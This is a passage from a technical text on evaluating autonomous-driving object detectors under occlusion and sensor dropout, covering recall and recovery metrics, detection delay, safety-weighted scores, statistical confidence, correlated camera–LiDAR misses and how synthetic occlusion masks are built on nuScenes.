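| Retention rate | 560 / 800 | 70% |
| Recovery fraction | (680 − 560) / (800 − 560) | 50% |
| Missed agents that the remedy finds | 140 / 440 | 32% |
| Found agents that the remedy loses | 20 / 560 | 4% |

The 50% recovery fraction is the share of the mask's damage that the remedy undoes, after subtracting new losses. It suits an engineer who wants to know how close the system has come to its performance without the mask. The 32% is the chance that the remedy finds a given agent that the masked detector missed, which is more relevant to the safety of a child the car hasn't noticed. Its denominator is all 440 missed agents, including those the detector couldn't find even on clean data. If the mask only removed detections, 200 of the 440 were already missed on clean data. A remedy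 that perfectly reversed the mask's effect would then find the other 240, scoring 100% on the recovery fraction but only 55% on the second measure. A similar measure can compare two viewpoints, using the share of agents hidden from one sensor that another sensor finds.

Both figures omit information that the last row of the table includes. The 20 newly lost agents might all be distant parked cars, or one might be a cyclist in the car's path. A net gain of 120 doesn't show whether the exchange was worthwhile, so it helps to list the losses one by one.

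The recovery fraction can exceed 100% if a remedy, such as an extra LiDAR, finds agents that the original detector never found. It is also unstable when the perturbation does little harm. If the mask reduces the count only from 800 to 790, a remedy that gains five agents has a recovery fraction of 50%, and one that loses ten more has a recovery fraction of −100%.

The measure of recovery is easy to inflate. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 would bring back many masked agents but also add many false detections, and the formula would still count the change as a remedy. The perturbed runs with and without the remedy therefore need the same false-alarm rate for a fair comparison. It also makes sense to test the remedy on clean data, because the car will use it in normal conditions too.

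### Recovery in time and distance

When the truck no longer hides the child, the car needs to find the child quickly, and counts over whole recordings are a poor guide to that. Recovery time is the number of frames from the moment an agent becomes visible again to the first frame in which the detector finds it. After a sensor failure, the clock starts at the first frame with complete data. If $D$ is the delay in frames, $f$ the number of frames per second and $v$ the car's speed, the car travels

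$$s = \frac{vD}{f}$$

before it finds the agent. At 30 km/h and ten frames per second, each frame of delay costs 0.83 m.

A child comes into view gradually, so the tester needs a rule for when to start timing the detection delay. Timing can start when the first point or pixel appears, or when a fixed share of the body is in view, which gives shorter delays. Agents that the detector never finds have no delay to record, and leaving them out of the results would make a bad detector look fast.

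Work on ordinary video has already dealt with several of these problems. *CaTDet* (2018) measured the average delay until first detection and compared detectors at equal precision, so that a detector could not lower its delay by reporting boxes everywhere. *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (Mao, Yang and Dally, 2019) found a flaw in this method. If a detector becomes more confident about an object late in the video, its overall precision rises. It can then reach the required precision with a lower confidence threshold, which lets through its early, low-confidence detections. In the paper's small example, the delay fell from two frames to zero although nothing about the early frames had changed. The paper instead compares detectors at a fixed number of false boxes per real object.

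Their average delay also caps each delay at 30 frames, so an object the detector never finds counts as 30. At each of six false-alarm levels, they convert the mean delay $\bar D$ into a chance of detection per frame, $p = 1/(\bar D + 1)$. They then average the six values of $p$ and convert the result back into frames. This gives more weight to the difference between zero and one frame of delay than to that between 14 and 15.

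Mao and colleagues tested whether mAP reflects late detection by deleting the first five detections of every object from a detector's output. Average delay rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames, but mAP only fell from 0.64 to 0.63. An object in their videos appears in about 150 frames on average, and mAP counts each frame equally, so the first five hardly affect the score. The added delay could matter a great deal for a car. At ten frames per second and 30 km/h, the car travels another 4 m in the extra 4.8 frames, and a hard stop from that speed takes 5 m.

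A remedy can improve mAP while delaying the first detection. When Mao and colleagues tested a method that pools information from neighbouring frames, mAP rose from 0.642 to 0.675, but average delay rose from 9.0 to 10.2 frames. In the case they plotted, the pooled detector's confidence rose slowly. They used general videos of animals and vehicles, so the size of the effects may differ in driving, but the same conflict is plausible for any remedy that relies on memory. Such a remedy can help the car keep track of a child it saw before a truck blocked its view, but delay detection of a child it has never seen.

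### Which agents to count

Occlusion makes it hard to decide which agents to include in the denominator of recall. Including completely hidden agents penalizes the detector for misses it couldn't avoid. For example, one perturbation in Robo3D randomly deletes 75%, 85% or 95% of the LiDAR points on vehicles and bicycles. Robo3D keeps all the ground-truth boxes, on the grounds that the objects would still be there in the real world. At 95% deletion, a distant car with 16 points has about a 44% chance of losing them all. Some of the measured loss therefore comes from the test itself and would be the same for every LiDAR detector.

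Removing hidden agents from the list creates a worse problem, because recall can rise when the detector finds fewer road users. Suppose a mask completely hides 150 of 1,000 agents and the detector finds 560 of the other 850, for a recall of 66%. If a larger mask hides 400 and the detector finds 540 of the remaining 600, recall rises by 24 points to 90%, even though the detector has found 20 fewer agents. If a mask hides every agent, there are none left to score.

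Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, show how much scoring choices can change a published result. They evaluated detectors at an intersection near Munich where both a car and roadside posts carry sensors. The original scoring covered every labelled agent visible from a roadside camera, and the detector using the car's own cameras and LiDAR had an mAP of 34.9%. The figure rose to 61.9% when Liao and colleagues dropped agents that were outside the view of the car's camera or fully hidden from it. They also tightened the overlap thresholds, which would have lowered the score, and stopped counting empty categories as zero, which would have raised it, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from dropping agents. The shorter list is reasonable for their purpose of judging detection from the car's position, but it leaves out the hidden agents that roadside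 sensors are best placed to reveal.

A careful test measures recall over both visible agents and all agents, because neither denominator is right for every purpose. The first measures the detector's performance, while the second measures how completely the car's perception system accounts for the agents around it. The tester takes a fixed list of all agents from the clean data and groups them by how much of each remains in view. The number of agents in each group matters as much as the recall.

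Recall can also be measured per agent instead of per frame. At ten frames per second, frame-by-frame recall counts a parked car that stays in view for 40 frames 40 times, but a child who runs across in half a second only five times. Counting each agent once, as found in time or not, removes this bias towards agents that stay in view longer.

### Weighting misses by consequence

Even with a sensible denominator, recall gives a missed van in a side street the same weight as a missed child ahead. Several measures are meant to weight each error by the harm it could do.

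Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, start from ordinary scores for detection and tracking and then multiply them by penalties. They predict where the car and each agent will be over the next 1.1 braking times. If an undetected agent comes within a minimum safe distance, they estimate the impact speed and assign a factor by the likely result:

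- 0.9 for almost no effect
- 0.75 for a risk of minor injury
- 0.5 for a risk of serious injury
- 0 for a probable death

The worst factor in a frame applies to the whole frame. A separate penalty for late detection starts 0.1 s after an agent enters the critical zone and reduces the score to zero once the delay reaches the car's braking time.

In a KITTI scene with nine agents, a detector found five and made no false detections, so its recall was 56% and its precision 100%. Its safety score was zero, however, because one of the four agents it missed was a cyclist on a collision course, which Volk and colleagues had created by increasing the recorded speeds. The safety score can also be high when recall is low. On a simulated country road with two agents, a detector with a recall of 14% scored 0.79, because the agent it mostly missed was too far away to matter yet.

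These results match common sense, but the scale isn't calibrated. Volk and colleagues chose the four factors by dividing the range into steps, and they label scores between 0.4 and 0.6 "good, low probability of minor injuries" without comparing the scores with crashes. In their KITTI test, the older camera detector YOLOv3 missed 40% of the agents and still scored 0.48, which falls in that band. A later measure, *EPSM* (2025), drops the tracking part and combines how necessary it is to detect an agent with how severe a collision would be. Pedestrians make all such predictions especially difficult because they can change direction abruptly, and *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a measure built around that uncertainty.

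Kaul and colleagues express a miss in physical units instead, as the hardest braking that the car would have needed at any moment while it was unaware of the agent. For an agent that isn't moving along the road, the required deceleration at distance $R$ is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2\,(R - v\,t_r)}$$

where $t_r$ is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 s. At 30 km/h, a child 14 m ahead requires 3.0 m/s². If the car finds the child only at 9 m, it needs 5.3 m/s², and at 7 m it needs 7.7 m/s², more than the hard stop of 7 m/s² used earlier. This converts a delay in metres directly into a demand on the brakes.

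By this and two related measures, between 65% and 93% of the errors that Kaul and colleagues examined fell below their thresholds for concern. Not all the errors above the thresholds were dangerous. Their first filter ignores lanes and keeps any agent that could conceivably reach the autonomous car, and about 90% of the "critical" missed cars in nuScenes were outside its path, typically more than 20 m to the side. The first filter kept 98% of the misses, while a stricter one kept 2%. The number of critical misses thus depends far more on the filter than on the detector, and they recommend the measures for finding failures to examine, not for certifying safety.

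Liao and colleagues weight a different kind of error, the position of a box. Placing a truck 1 m too far away is more dangerous than placing it 1 m too close, though ordinary scores treat the two alike. Their measure, USC, checks how fully the predicted box covers the agent as seen from the car, and whether the box's near side is at least as close as the agent's. They average USC over classes and combine it with NDS:

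$$\text{NDS-USC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{NDS} + \text{mAUSC})$$

The choice of metric changes which detector ranks higher. After the same additional training, the camera detector PETR scored higher than PGD, another camera detector, on mAP (53.3% to 47.3%) and NDS (52.4% to 48.9%), but PGD scored slightly higher on NDS-USC (65.3% to 64.7%).

Unlike the other weighted measures, this one has some evidence linking it to collisions. In simulated driving, the absolute correlation between a detector's score and its collision rate was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS and 0.93 for NDS-USC. Liao and colleagues also trained a complete driving model, SparseDrive, to favour covering the near side of agents. The collision rate of its planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, even though its NDS dropped from 52.4% to 51.5%.

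NDS-USC is the measure most closely linked to simulated collisions, but it has a serious weakness for occlusion tests. USC covers only boxes that matched an agent, so a completely missed child doesn't lower it. Misses count only through mAP, which makes up half of NDS and therefore a quarter of the combined score. As a result, a mask that makes a detector miss agents may barely change NDS-USC.

### How sure the numbers are

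Pairing makes small differences easier to establish. In the worked example, the remedy changed the outcome for 160 agents, with 140 gains and 20 losses. If it had no real effect, gains and losses would be about equally likely, and a split this uneven would be extremely improbable. This comparison of gains with losses is McNemar's test, and it ignores the 840 agents whose outcome stayed the same. With $b$ gains and $c$ losses among $n$ agents, the standard error of the change in recall is

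$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which here is 1.2 percentage points. The remedy therefore adds 12 points of recall, give or take 2.4 at 95% confidence. Two separate samples of 1,000 agents with the same recalls would have a margin of 4.2 points.

The calculation assumes that the 1,000 outcomes are independent, and in driving data they aren't. Kaul and colleagues describe a car almost directly ahead that BEVFusion missed for about 16 s. The dataset has ten labelled frames per second, so this one failure adds about 160 misses to a frame-by-frame count. Mao and colleagues measured the effect more generally. Given the average delay of one of their detectors, 5.3% of objects should have taken more than 100 frames to detect if frames were independent, but 10.2% did. For a faster detector, the expected figure was 0.4% and the actual figure was 3.6%. Some objects stay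 hard to detect from frame to frame, often because they are small, blurred or largely hidden.

If the 1,000 entries came from 50 agents, each seen in 20 frames with the same outcome every time, there would be only 50 independent results. The margin of error would grow by a factor of √20, from 2.4 points to about 11, and the 12-point gain would be barely distinguishable from zero.

A practical solution is to resample whole scenes. From a recording with 100 scenes, the tester draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the recall loss or recovery fraction from all their frames. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results gives the margin. The tester keeps each scene's clean, perturbed and remedied runs together, which preserves the benefit of pairing. The method needs a fair number of scenes, because a handful can't represent the variety of streets, however often the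 tester redraws them. If the perturbation is random, such as randomly deleted LiDAR points, the tester should also repeat it with different random seeds.

The delay figures of Mao and colleagues illustrate why it is useful to pair results within scenes. They split their videos into three parts, across which the average delay ranged from 9.3 to 11.5 frames for the detector that pools frames and from 8.6 to 9.5 for the ordinary detector. The ranges overlap, but the pooling detector was slower in every part, so the ranking is more secure than the overlap suggests.

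Safety claims often rest on a test with no misses at all, and for those a simple rule applies. If the true chance of a miss is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent encounters without one is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

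After 300 encounters without a miss, the miss rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 encounters without a miss. A single miss in $n$ encounters raises the upper bound on the miss rate from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

The encounters have to be independent, so 300 frames of one child count as about one encounter. They also have to resemble the situations the claim covers. If a car brakes correctly 300 times for the same dummy stepping out from behind the same truck on dry asphalt, the 1% limit applies only to that scenario.

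## Recorded driving: which agents are missed under natural occlusion

The most readily available evidence on occlusion comes from recordings of ordinary driving, where parked vans, trees and other road users hide agents. Researchers run a detector on the recordings and check which annotated agents it misses. To connect those misses with occlusion, they also need to know how much of each agent was hidden, but the labels for that are crude.

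### How annotators grade occlusion

Every annotated agent in nuScenes has a visibility level, which the tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to nuScenes* defines as the fraction of the agent's pixels visible in the images from all six cameras. The level is recorded as one of four bands: 0–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and 80–100%. The lowest band includes both a child whose head shows above a bonnet and a child no camera can see. The level describes only the cameras' view, so the roof-mounted LiDAR may have a clear line of sight to an agent in the lowest band.

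KITTI grades occlusion in words, and its leaderboard combines these grades with other measures of difficulty into easy, medium and hard. According to Fong and colleagues, most papers compare results only for medium-difficulty cars, which provides little information about heavily hidden pedestrians. Waymo's harder category depends partly on the number of LiDAR points, so it can include both a distant cyclist in plain view and a nearby one behind a van.

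Camera-based pedestrian datasets do measure occlusion in percentages, but they label the same percentage differently. *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, 2022) compares the bands used in each dataset. A pedestrian who is 38% hidden has "low" occlusion in EuroCity Persons, "partial" occlusion in the Daimler Tsinghua dataset and "heavy" occlusion in CityPersons.

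The percentages also involve guesswork. In CityPersons, annotators draw a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, guessing the position of either end if it is hidden. A fixed ratio of width to height turns this line into a box for the whole body, and the annotators draw a second box around the visible part. The difference in area gives the occlusion percentage. If a lamp post crosses the middle of the body, the visible part still spans the body's full width and height, so the method records almost no occlusion.

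Gilroy and colleagues propose a more repeatable way to estimate occlusion. Software looks for 17 points on the body, such as shoulders and knees, and adds up the visible body parts using percentages adapted from a medical rule for estimating the extent of burns. The head counts for 9% and each leg for 18%, so a bonnet that hides both legs gives 36% occlusion. On 200 images with obstacles pasted in, the new estimates were closer to the share of hidden pixels than the CityPersons method's were. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the same segmentation network helped produce both its estimates and the reference values. The KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo datasets all predate the method. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) found no earlier objective measurement of pedestrian detection across the full range of occlusion levels.

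### Two detectors and four outcomes

Cao and colleagues grouped objects by which sensors had detected them rather than by occlusion label. They used StreamPETR as the camera detector and TransFusion-L as the LiDAR detector. Each of the 187,544 objects in the nuScenes validation scenes had one of four outcomes, shown here as percentages of each row.

| Objects | Neither found it | LiDAR only | Camera only | Both |
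|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.2 | 22.4 | 8.6 | 37.8 |
| Cars | 23.0 | 19.6 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Trucks | 26.4 | 24.2 | 2.9 | 46.5 |
| Pedestrians | 37.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 28.4 |
| Bicycles | 46.0 | 18.5 | 14.2 | 21.3 |
| Traffic cones | 38.7 | 14.3 | 16.8 | 30.2 |
| 0–10 m away | 5.2 | 13.5 | 10.4 | 70.9 |
| 10–30 m | 19.7 | 22.8 | 11.3 | 46.2 |
| 30–50 m | 35.2 | 26.9 | 7.7 | 30.2 |
| Over 50 m | 58.3 | 18.8 | 3.8 | 19.1 |

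Both detectors missed about one object in twenty within 10 m and one in five at 10–30 m, the range in which a car on a city street has to react to a child. The camera helped most with small objects. It alone found 16.8% of cones but only 2.9% of trucks, which are large enough to return many laser points. It added the most at 10–30 m, where small objects return few laser points but still look large enough in the image to detect. The LiDAR detector's recall was 7 percentage points higher than the camera detector's in front of the car and 20 percentage points higher behind it, probably because the rear camera spreads its pixels over a wider angle.

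Distance and a low point count do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Cao and colleagues trained a model to predict each object's outcome from its distance, direction, point count, visibility level, class and size, then calculated Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. The interaction between distance and point count, which is their joint contribution beyond their separate effects, averaged 0.087, compared with 0.049 for the direct effect of viewing direction.

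In the same data, when a nearby traffic cone returned fewer than five LiDAR points, the camera detector alone found it about 67% of the time. When a distant pedestrian returned few points, both detectors missed it 82% of the time. A camera can make up for missing LiDAR points at short range, but at long range the agent is also small in the image. These patterns help predict a miss but don't establish its cause.

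The percentages depend on the choice of detectors, so Cao and colleagues repeated the analysis with others. With the camera detector FCOS3D (29.8% mAP), the camera alone found 6.4% of pedestrians and 2.6% of cars. With StreamPETR (55.0% mAP), the figures were 13.7% and 5.3%. The pedestrian figure was about two and a half times the car figure in both cases, and roughly three times the car figure on KITTI and Waymo. Stronger detectors reduced the share of objects that both sensors missed. The differences between classes are therefore better established than the 31.2% figure.

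The 31.2% also depends on the scoring rule, which required a detected box to overlap the true one by at least 30% as seen from above. If a pedestrian's box is 0.9 m long, an otherwise perfect detection fails when it is more than 48 cm too near or too far, while the margin for a 4.73 m car is about 2.5 m. Some of the "missed" pedestrians may therefore have been detected but placed slightly wrong, most likely by the camera detector. Fong and colleagues cite a comparison in which camera detectors beat LiDAR detectors once the scoring allowed for errors in distance.

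### Testing for independent failures

Carmakers combine cameras and LiDAR partly so that each can detect objects the other misses. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that their misses should be approximately independent even in bad weather, because fog or snow may cause a camera to miss an object but a LiDAR to detect one that isn't there. If that is right, the chance that both miss an object is roughly the product of their separate miss rates.

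In the data from Cao and colleagues, the LiDAR detector missed 39.8% of objects and the camera detector missed 53.6%. If the failures were independent, both detectors would have missed 0.398 × 0.536, or 21%, of objects. Both missed 31%, which is about 18,500 more objects. The camera detector found 46% of all objects but only 22% of those that the LiDAR detector had missed. Adding the camera therefore raised the share of objects found by 8.6 percentage points, instead of the 18.5 expected from independent failures.

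Distance could explain why the two detectors miss some of the same objects, since both sensors do worse on faraway ones. The next table repeats the calculation within each distance band. Its last column is the correlation between the two detectors' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide.

| Distance | LiDAR misses | Camera misses | Both, predicted | Both, observed | Correlation |
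|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 15.6% | 18.7% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 31.0% | 42.5% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 62.1% | 77.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |

The observed figure is higher in every band. Any mix of distances consistent with the overall 31% gives an average prediction between 23% and 25%, so differences between the bands explain only about a fifth to a third of the excess over 21%. Differences in distance within the bands probably explain some of the rest, because an agent at 10 m returns about nine times as many points as the same agent at 30 m.

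Objects that return no LiDAR points are another shared cause of misses. Cao and colleagues labelled every annotated object, and *Far3Det* reports that 15.6% of annotated objects in nuScenes as a whole have no LiDAR points. If the same share applies here and both detectors missed all of these objects, they would account for half of the 31%. Both detectors would then miss 18% of the remaining objects, compared with 13% if their misses were independent, so the gap would be smaller but would remain.

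A camera and a LiDAR can miss the same pedestrians without affecting each other, because one obstacle can block both. In a hypothetical example, half of all pedestrians stand in the open, where each detector misses 10%, and half stand behind vans, where each misses 90%. If misses are independent within each group, both detectors miss the same 1% of the first group and 81% of the second, or 41% of all pedestrians. Each detector misses 50% overall, so assuming independence across all pedestrians would give a joint miss rate of only 25%. Cameras and LiDAR on the same car are mounted close together, and an obstacle that blocks them would usually also block a third sensor mounted beside them.

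Shared causes matter most when a safety argument multiplies small probabilities. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive an approximation for two systems that each fail with a small probability $p$ and whose failures have correlation $\rho$:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \rho\,p + p^2$$

If two systems each miss one agent in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same agent about one time in a million. A correlation of only 0.01 raises that to about one in 90,000. With the correlation of 0.16 measured within 10 m, it would be one in 6,200, so adding the second system would reduce misses by a factor of six instead of 1,000. This last estimate is only illustrative, because a correlation measured on single frames, at miss rates of 16–19%, may not hold for the rare failures of a complete vehicle.

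Proving independence also takes a lot of data. Gottschalk and colleagues show that demonstrating a low enough correlation takes about as much data as measuring the joint failure rate directly, which for a rate of one in a million means several million independent encounters. They also trained pairs of image classifiers to test how much separate development helps. On handwritten letters, the correlation between errors was 0.71 when the two networks shared training data and 0.58 when they didn't, while changing the network design made almost no difference. Their images were far simpler than traffic scenes, so these correlations don't apply to cars.

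Weather and light can also be shared causes of sensor faults. Fog removes real LiDAR points as well as creating false ones, whereas the argument for independence includes only the false ones. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that strong light can overexpose cameras and saturate LiDAR at the same time, and that this significantly increased safety violations. Tests that disable one sensor at a time won't reveal such combined faults, and Possenti and colleagues found that earlier studies of sensor faults had given them only marginal attention.

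### Coverage by visibility and range

Cao and colleagues broke their outcomes down by class and distance, but not by how much of each object was visible. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) gives a breakdown by visibility for a different kind of detector. In that system, an image model called SAM3 takes text prompts such as "pedestrian" and "traffic cone" and outlines matching objects in the camera images. Simple rules then fit a 3D box to the LiDAR points inside each outline. No part of the system was trained on nuScenes.

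The table shows the share of objects that the system covered, by the annotated visibility band.

| Visible to the cameras | Objects | 0–15 m | 15–30 m | Over 30 m | All distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 67,875 | 96% | 87% | 68% | 86% |
| 60–80% | 17,831 | 96% | 85% | 60% | 79% |
| 40–60% | 12,789 | 92% | 79% | 54% | 71% |
| 0–40% | 23,468 | 80% | 59% | 33% | 52% |

Coverage fell from 96% for near, almost fully visible objects to 33% for distant, mostly hidden ones. Moderate occlusion reduced coverage only slightly at close range, and the sharpest drop came in the lowest visibility band. For a car in city traffic, the most worrying figure may be the 80% coverage of mostly hidden objects within 15 m (bottom left cell). The system missed about 700 annotated objects in that cell, though a parked car that stays in view for several seconds counts once in every annotated frame.

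"Covered" is a lenient standard because it only requires a box within 4 m of the object, the loosest nuScenes matching distance. If one box can count for several objects, a hidden pedestrian beside a visible one would count as covered. False alarms don't reduce coverage either, and the system produced many. Even after discarding outlines with a confidence below 0.2, it returned 277,291 boxes for about 122,000 objects. Its coverage was 77% overall, but its mAP was only 29.8%. The system also requires an outline in the image and at least three LiDAR points inside it, so it misses objects hidden from either sensor. A detector that can work from one sensor might do better in the bottom row.

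### Agents that never enter the score

Deniz and Koçyiğit also show how many objects standard nuScenes scoring removes from the validation scenes because they have neither LiDAR nor radar points. The scenes contain 134,565 annotated objects within the official scoring distances (50 m for vehicles, 40 m for pedestrians and two-wheelers, and 30 m for cones and barriers). The filter removes 9% of these, including 6,479 car annotations and 2,178 pedestrian annotations, which leaves 121,861.

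Because of the filter, detectors aren't penalized for misses they couldn't avoid, but they are never tested on fully hidden agents. The filter also removes some agents in plain view that are too far away to return a laser point, even if a camera could detect them.

Training often uses the same filter. The *nuscenes dataset* code in MMDetection3D, a common 3D-detection toolbox, drops boxes without points when it loads the annotations. A network trained this way never learns that an agent can still be there after its last point disappears. In scoring, *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct box around a hidden agent, such as the child behind the truck, counts as a false alarm.

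The 9% understates how many agents are hidden, because annotations often stop when an agent disappears from view, so the filter has nothing to remove. Papais and colleagues built an extended dataset that restores such agents, and they estimate that about 30% of agents are completely unobservable at any given moment. Their figure also includes agents that have moved out of sensor range. The choice of denominator determines whether recall counts hidden agents. Recall calculated after the filter excludes them, so it can't support a claim about them.

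### Occlusion mixed with other causes

The coverage table shows a drop from 86% in the highest visibility band to 52% in the lowest. About a quarter of this 34-point difference is due to distance, because hidden objects also tend to be further away. Of the objects in the lowest band, 42% were more than 30 m from the car, compared with 21% in the highest. If the lowest band had the same mix of distances as the highest, its coverage would be 61%, and the difference would shrink to 25 points.

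Occlusion may not explain all of the remaining 25 points either. Some may be due to class, because the kinds of object that are often hidden may also be harder to detect in full view. Crowding also complicates the result, because people in a group hide one another, but a detector can also lose one of them when its clean-up step wrongly removes one of two neighbouring boxes as a duplicate. That person is then recorded as a partly hidden pedestrian the detector missed, even if enough of the body was visible to detect.

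Other biases make occlusion look less harmful than it is. The coverage table leaves out objects with no LiDAR or radar points, so the most thoroughly hidden agents are missing from its bottom row. That row also includes agents that were barely visible to the cameras but clearly visible to the LiDAR. Given enough data, statistical adjustment can correct for distance and class, but not for unannotated agents or unmeasured visibility. A recording also doesn't show whether the detector would have detected the same child, at the same spot and in the same light, if the van had not been there.

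## How occlusion masks and dropout perturbations are built

A tester can answer that question by editing a recording so that only the sensor data change, while the street, the light and the child stay the same. The result is more informative the more closely the edit resembles a real obstacle or a real fault, but many published edits resemble neither closely.

### Occluded nuScenes, operation by operation

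Kumar and colleagues edit data from all three kinds of sensor in nuScenes. They distribute camera images with four kinds of lens contamination already applied, and scripts that apply three kinds of loss to the radar data and three to the LiDAR data. In the formulas below, $I$ is the original image and $I'$ is the edited one.

The dirt script divides each image into a 10 × 10 grid and places random patches in the cells, making them stronger where the image is bright. Three layers of patches, $M_0$ to $M_2$, then change the brightness of the pixels:

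$$I' = \text{clip}\Big(I + \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{2} M_k\Big)$$

The clip operation keeps the result between 0 and 255. The opacity $\alpha$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3 over three severity levels. Each cell of a nuScenes image is 160 pixels wide and 90 high. A child who is 1.1 m tall and 14 m in front of the car appears roughly 90 pixels tall and 30 wide, so one patch can cover the whole child.

The water script first smears the entire image with a blur kernel $K$, then blends in a layer of droplets $O$:

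$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,(K * I) + \alpha\, O$$

It uses opacities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but these are a poor guide to severity. Kumar and colleagues compared clean and edited images with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Dirt lowered the index by 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88 at the three levels, and water lowered it by 0.28, 0.29 and 0.45. "Strong" water therefore changes the image about as much as "light" dirt does. The first two water levels barely differ, probably because the smear is at full strength in both and $\alpha$ only changes the droplets.

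For scratches, the script lays a scratch texture $S$ over the image, with a transparency that varies from pixel to pixel:

$$I' = (1-\alpha(x,y))\,I + \alpha(x,y)\,S$$

This draws thin, sharp lines, but a camera focused on the road would blur a scratch on its lens into a wider, fainter streak, and headlights would flare along it.

The fourth effect, soiling, takes the outlines of real dirt from WoodScape, a dataset recorded with fisheye cameras. The script softens each outline into a mask $M'$ with values from 0 to 1, and blurs the image inside it with a Gaussian filter $G$:

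$$I' = I\,(1-M') + G * (I\,M')$$

The blur kernels are 15, 51, 101 or 251 pixels wide. The smallest softens the outline of the child at 14 m, while the largest is nearly three times the child's height and would leave little to detect. Soiling lowered the similarity by only 0.074, but that is an average over all four sizes. The blur resembles mist on the lens more than mud, which would block light instead of spreading it.

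Mud on a sensor stays in one place for minutes, so a simulated dirt pattern should stay fixed for the whole scene. If the pattern changes every frame, a detector that combines frames may see a child through the shifting gaps.

The radar scripts have a similar problem with time. The first disables one of the five radars, chosen at random for each frame, so a radar that drops out in one frame has only a one in five chance of being missing in the next. This imitates a loose connection better than a dead unit. The second script deletes between 0% and 99% of one radar's points at random. The third adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1–2 m to each point's coordinates to imitate heavy rain and fog. At 2 m, the noise moves echoes an average of 2.5 m along the ground, far enough to move a pedestrian's echo from the pavement into the road. Bad weather mainly weakens radar echoes, and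 a misaligned radar would shift all its points together, so adding independent noise to each point matches neither very well.

The LiDAR scripts delete points in three ways:

- **By region:** every point in front of the car ($x > 0$), behind it, to the left or to the right.
- **By angle:** every point within a cone. For a forward cone of width $\alpha$, these are the points with $x > 0$ and $|\theta| \le \alpha/2$, where $\theta = \tan^{-1}(y/x)$. The examples are 30°, 60° and 90° wide.
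- **At random:** 0–99% of all points, each with the same chance of deletion.

Kumar and colleagues checked the edits by eye and confirmed that three perception systems performed worse on the edited data. The drop in performance shows that the edits are harmful but gives little evidence about whether they are realistic. The researchers acknowledge that synthetic occlusion only approximates real degradation and that very high dropout rates are stress tests.

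### A deleted cone is not a parked truck

The region and angle scripts are meant to imitate blind spots behind large vehicles. A real truck reflects the laser, which adds points to the data, and it hides only what lies behind it. The scripts, however, delete the truck and everything in front of it as well as everything behind it.

Suppose a truck is parked 10 m ahead, with a cyclist in front of it at 6 m and a child behind it at 20 m.

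| Edit | Truck | Cyclist | Child | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the front half or a cone | LiDAR points deleted | LiDAR points deleted | LiDAR points deleted | Unchanged |
| Delete 90% of points at random | Thinned out | Thinned out | Thinned out | Unchanged |
| Shadow mask | Points and pixels added | Unchanged | Hidden from LiDAR and cameras | Truck covers the child |

The rear of a truck 2.5 m wide spans about 14° at 10 m, so even the 30° cone is twice as wide as it should be. The cone also removes the truck's own points, so a car that would slow down beside a parked truck has nothing to slow down for.

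### Building a shadow mask

A shadow mask removes only the data that a given obstacle would block. To build one, the tester checks whether the obstacle lies between a sensor and each point the sensor recorded.

Describe the obstacle as a box with half-lengths $h_x$, $h_y$ and $h_z$, and put the origin of the coordinates at its centre. Let $s$ be the position of the sensor and $q$ a recorded point. The laser ray is $s + t\,(q-s)$, with $t = 0$ at the sensor and $t = 1$ at the recorded point. Along each axis $i$, the ray enters and leaves the box's extent at the smaller and larger of

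$$t_i = \frac{\pm h_i - s_i}{q_i - s_i}$$

Call these $t_i^-$ and $t_i^+$. The ray is inside the box only while it is within the extent on all three axes, which is between

$$t_{\text{in}} = \max_i t_i^- \qquad \text{and} \qquad t_{\text{out}} = \min_i t_i^+$$

If $t_{\text{in}}$ is larger than $t_{\text{out}}$, the ray misses the box. If the ray hits and $t_{\text{in}}$ is between 0 and 1, the obstacle blocks the point. In the example, a ray to the child at 20 m hits the truck at $t = 10/20 = 0.5$, so the child's point is removed. A ray to the cyclist at 6 m would reach the truck at $t = 10/6 = 1.67$, beyond the recorded point, so the cyclist's point stays.

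The complete recipe has seven steps:

1. **Place the obstacle.** Choose a size and a fixed position on the map, away from the recording car's path and from every annotated agent's. A real truck copied from another recording looks more natural than a plain box.

2. **Find the blocked rays.** Cast them from each sensor's own position. The origin of the nuScenes vehicle coordinates is the midpoint of the rear axle, according to Caesar and colleagues. Rays cast from there would start close to the ground, and a parked car would hide people whom the roof LiDAR can see.

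3. **Delete the returns beyond the obstacle**, using the test above.

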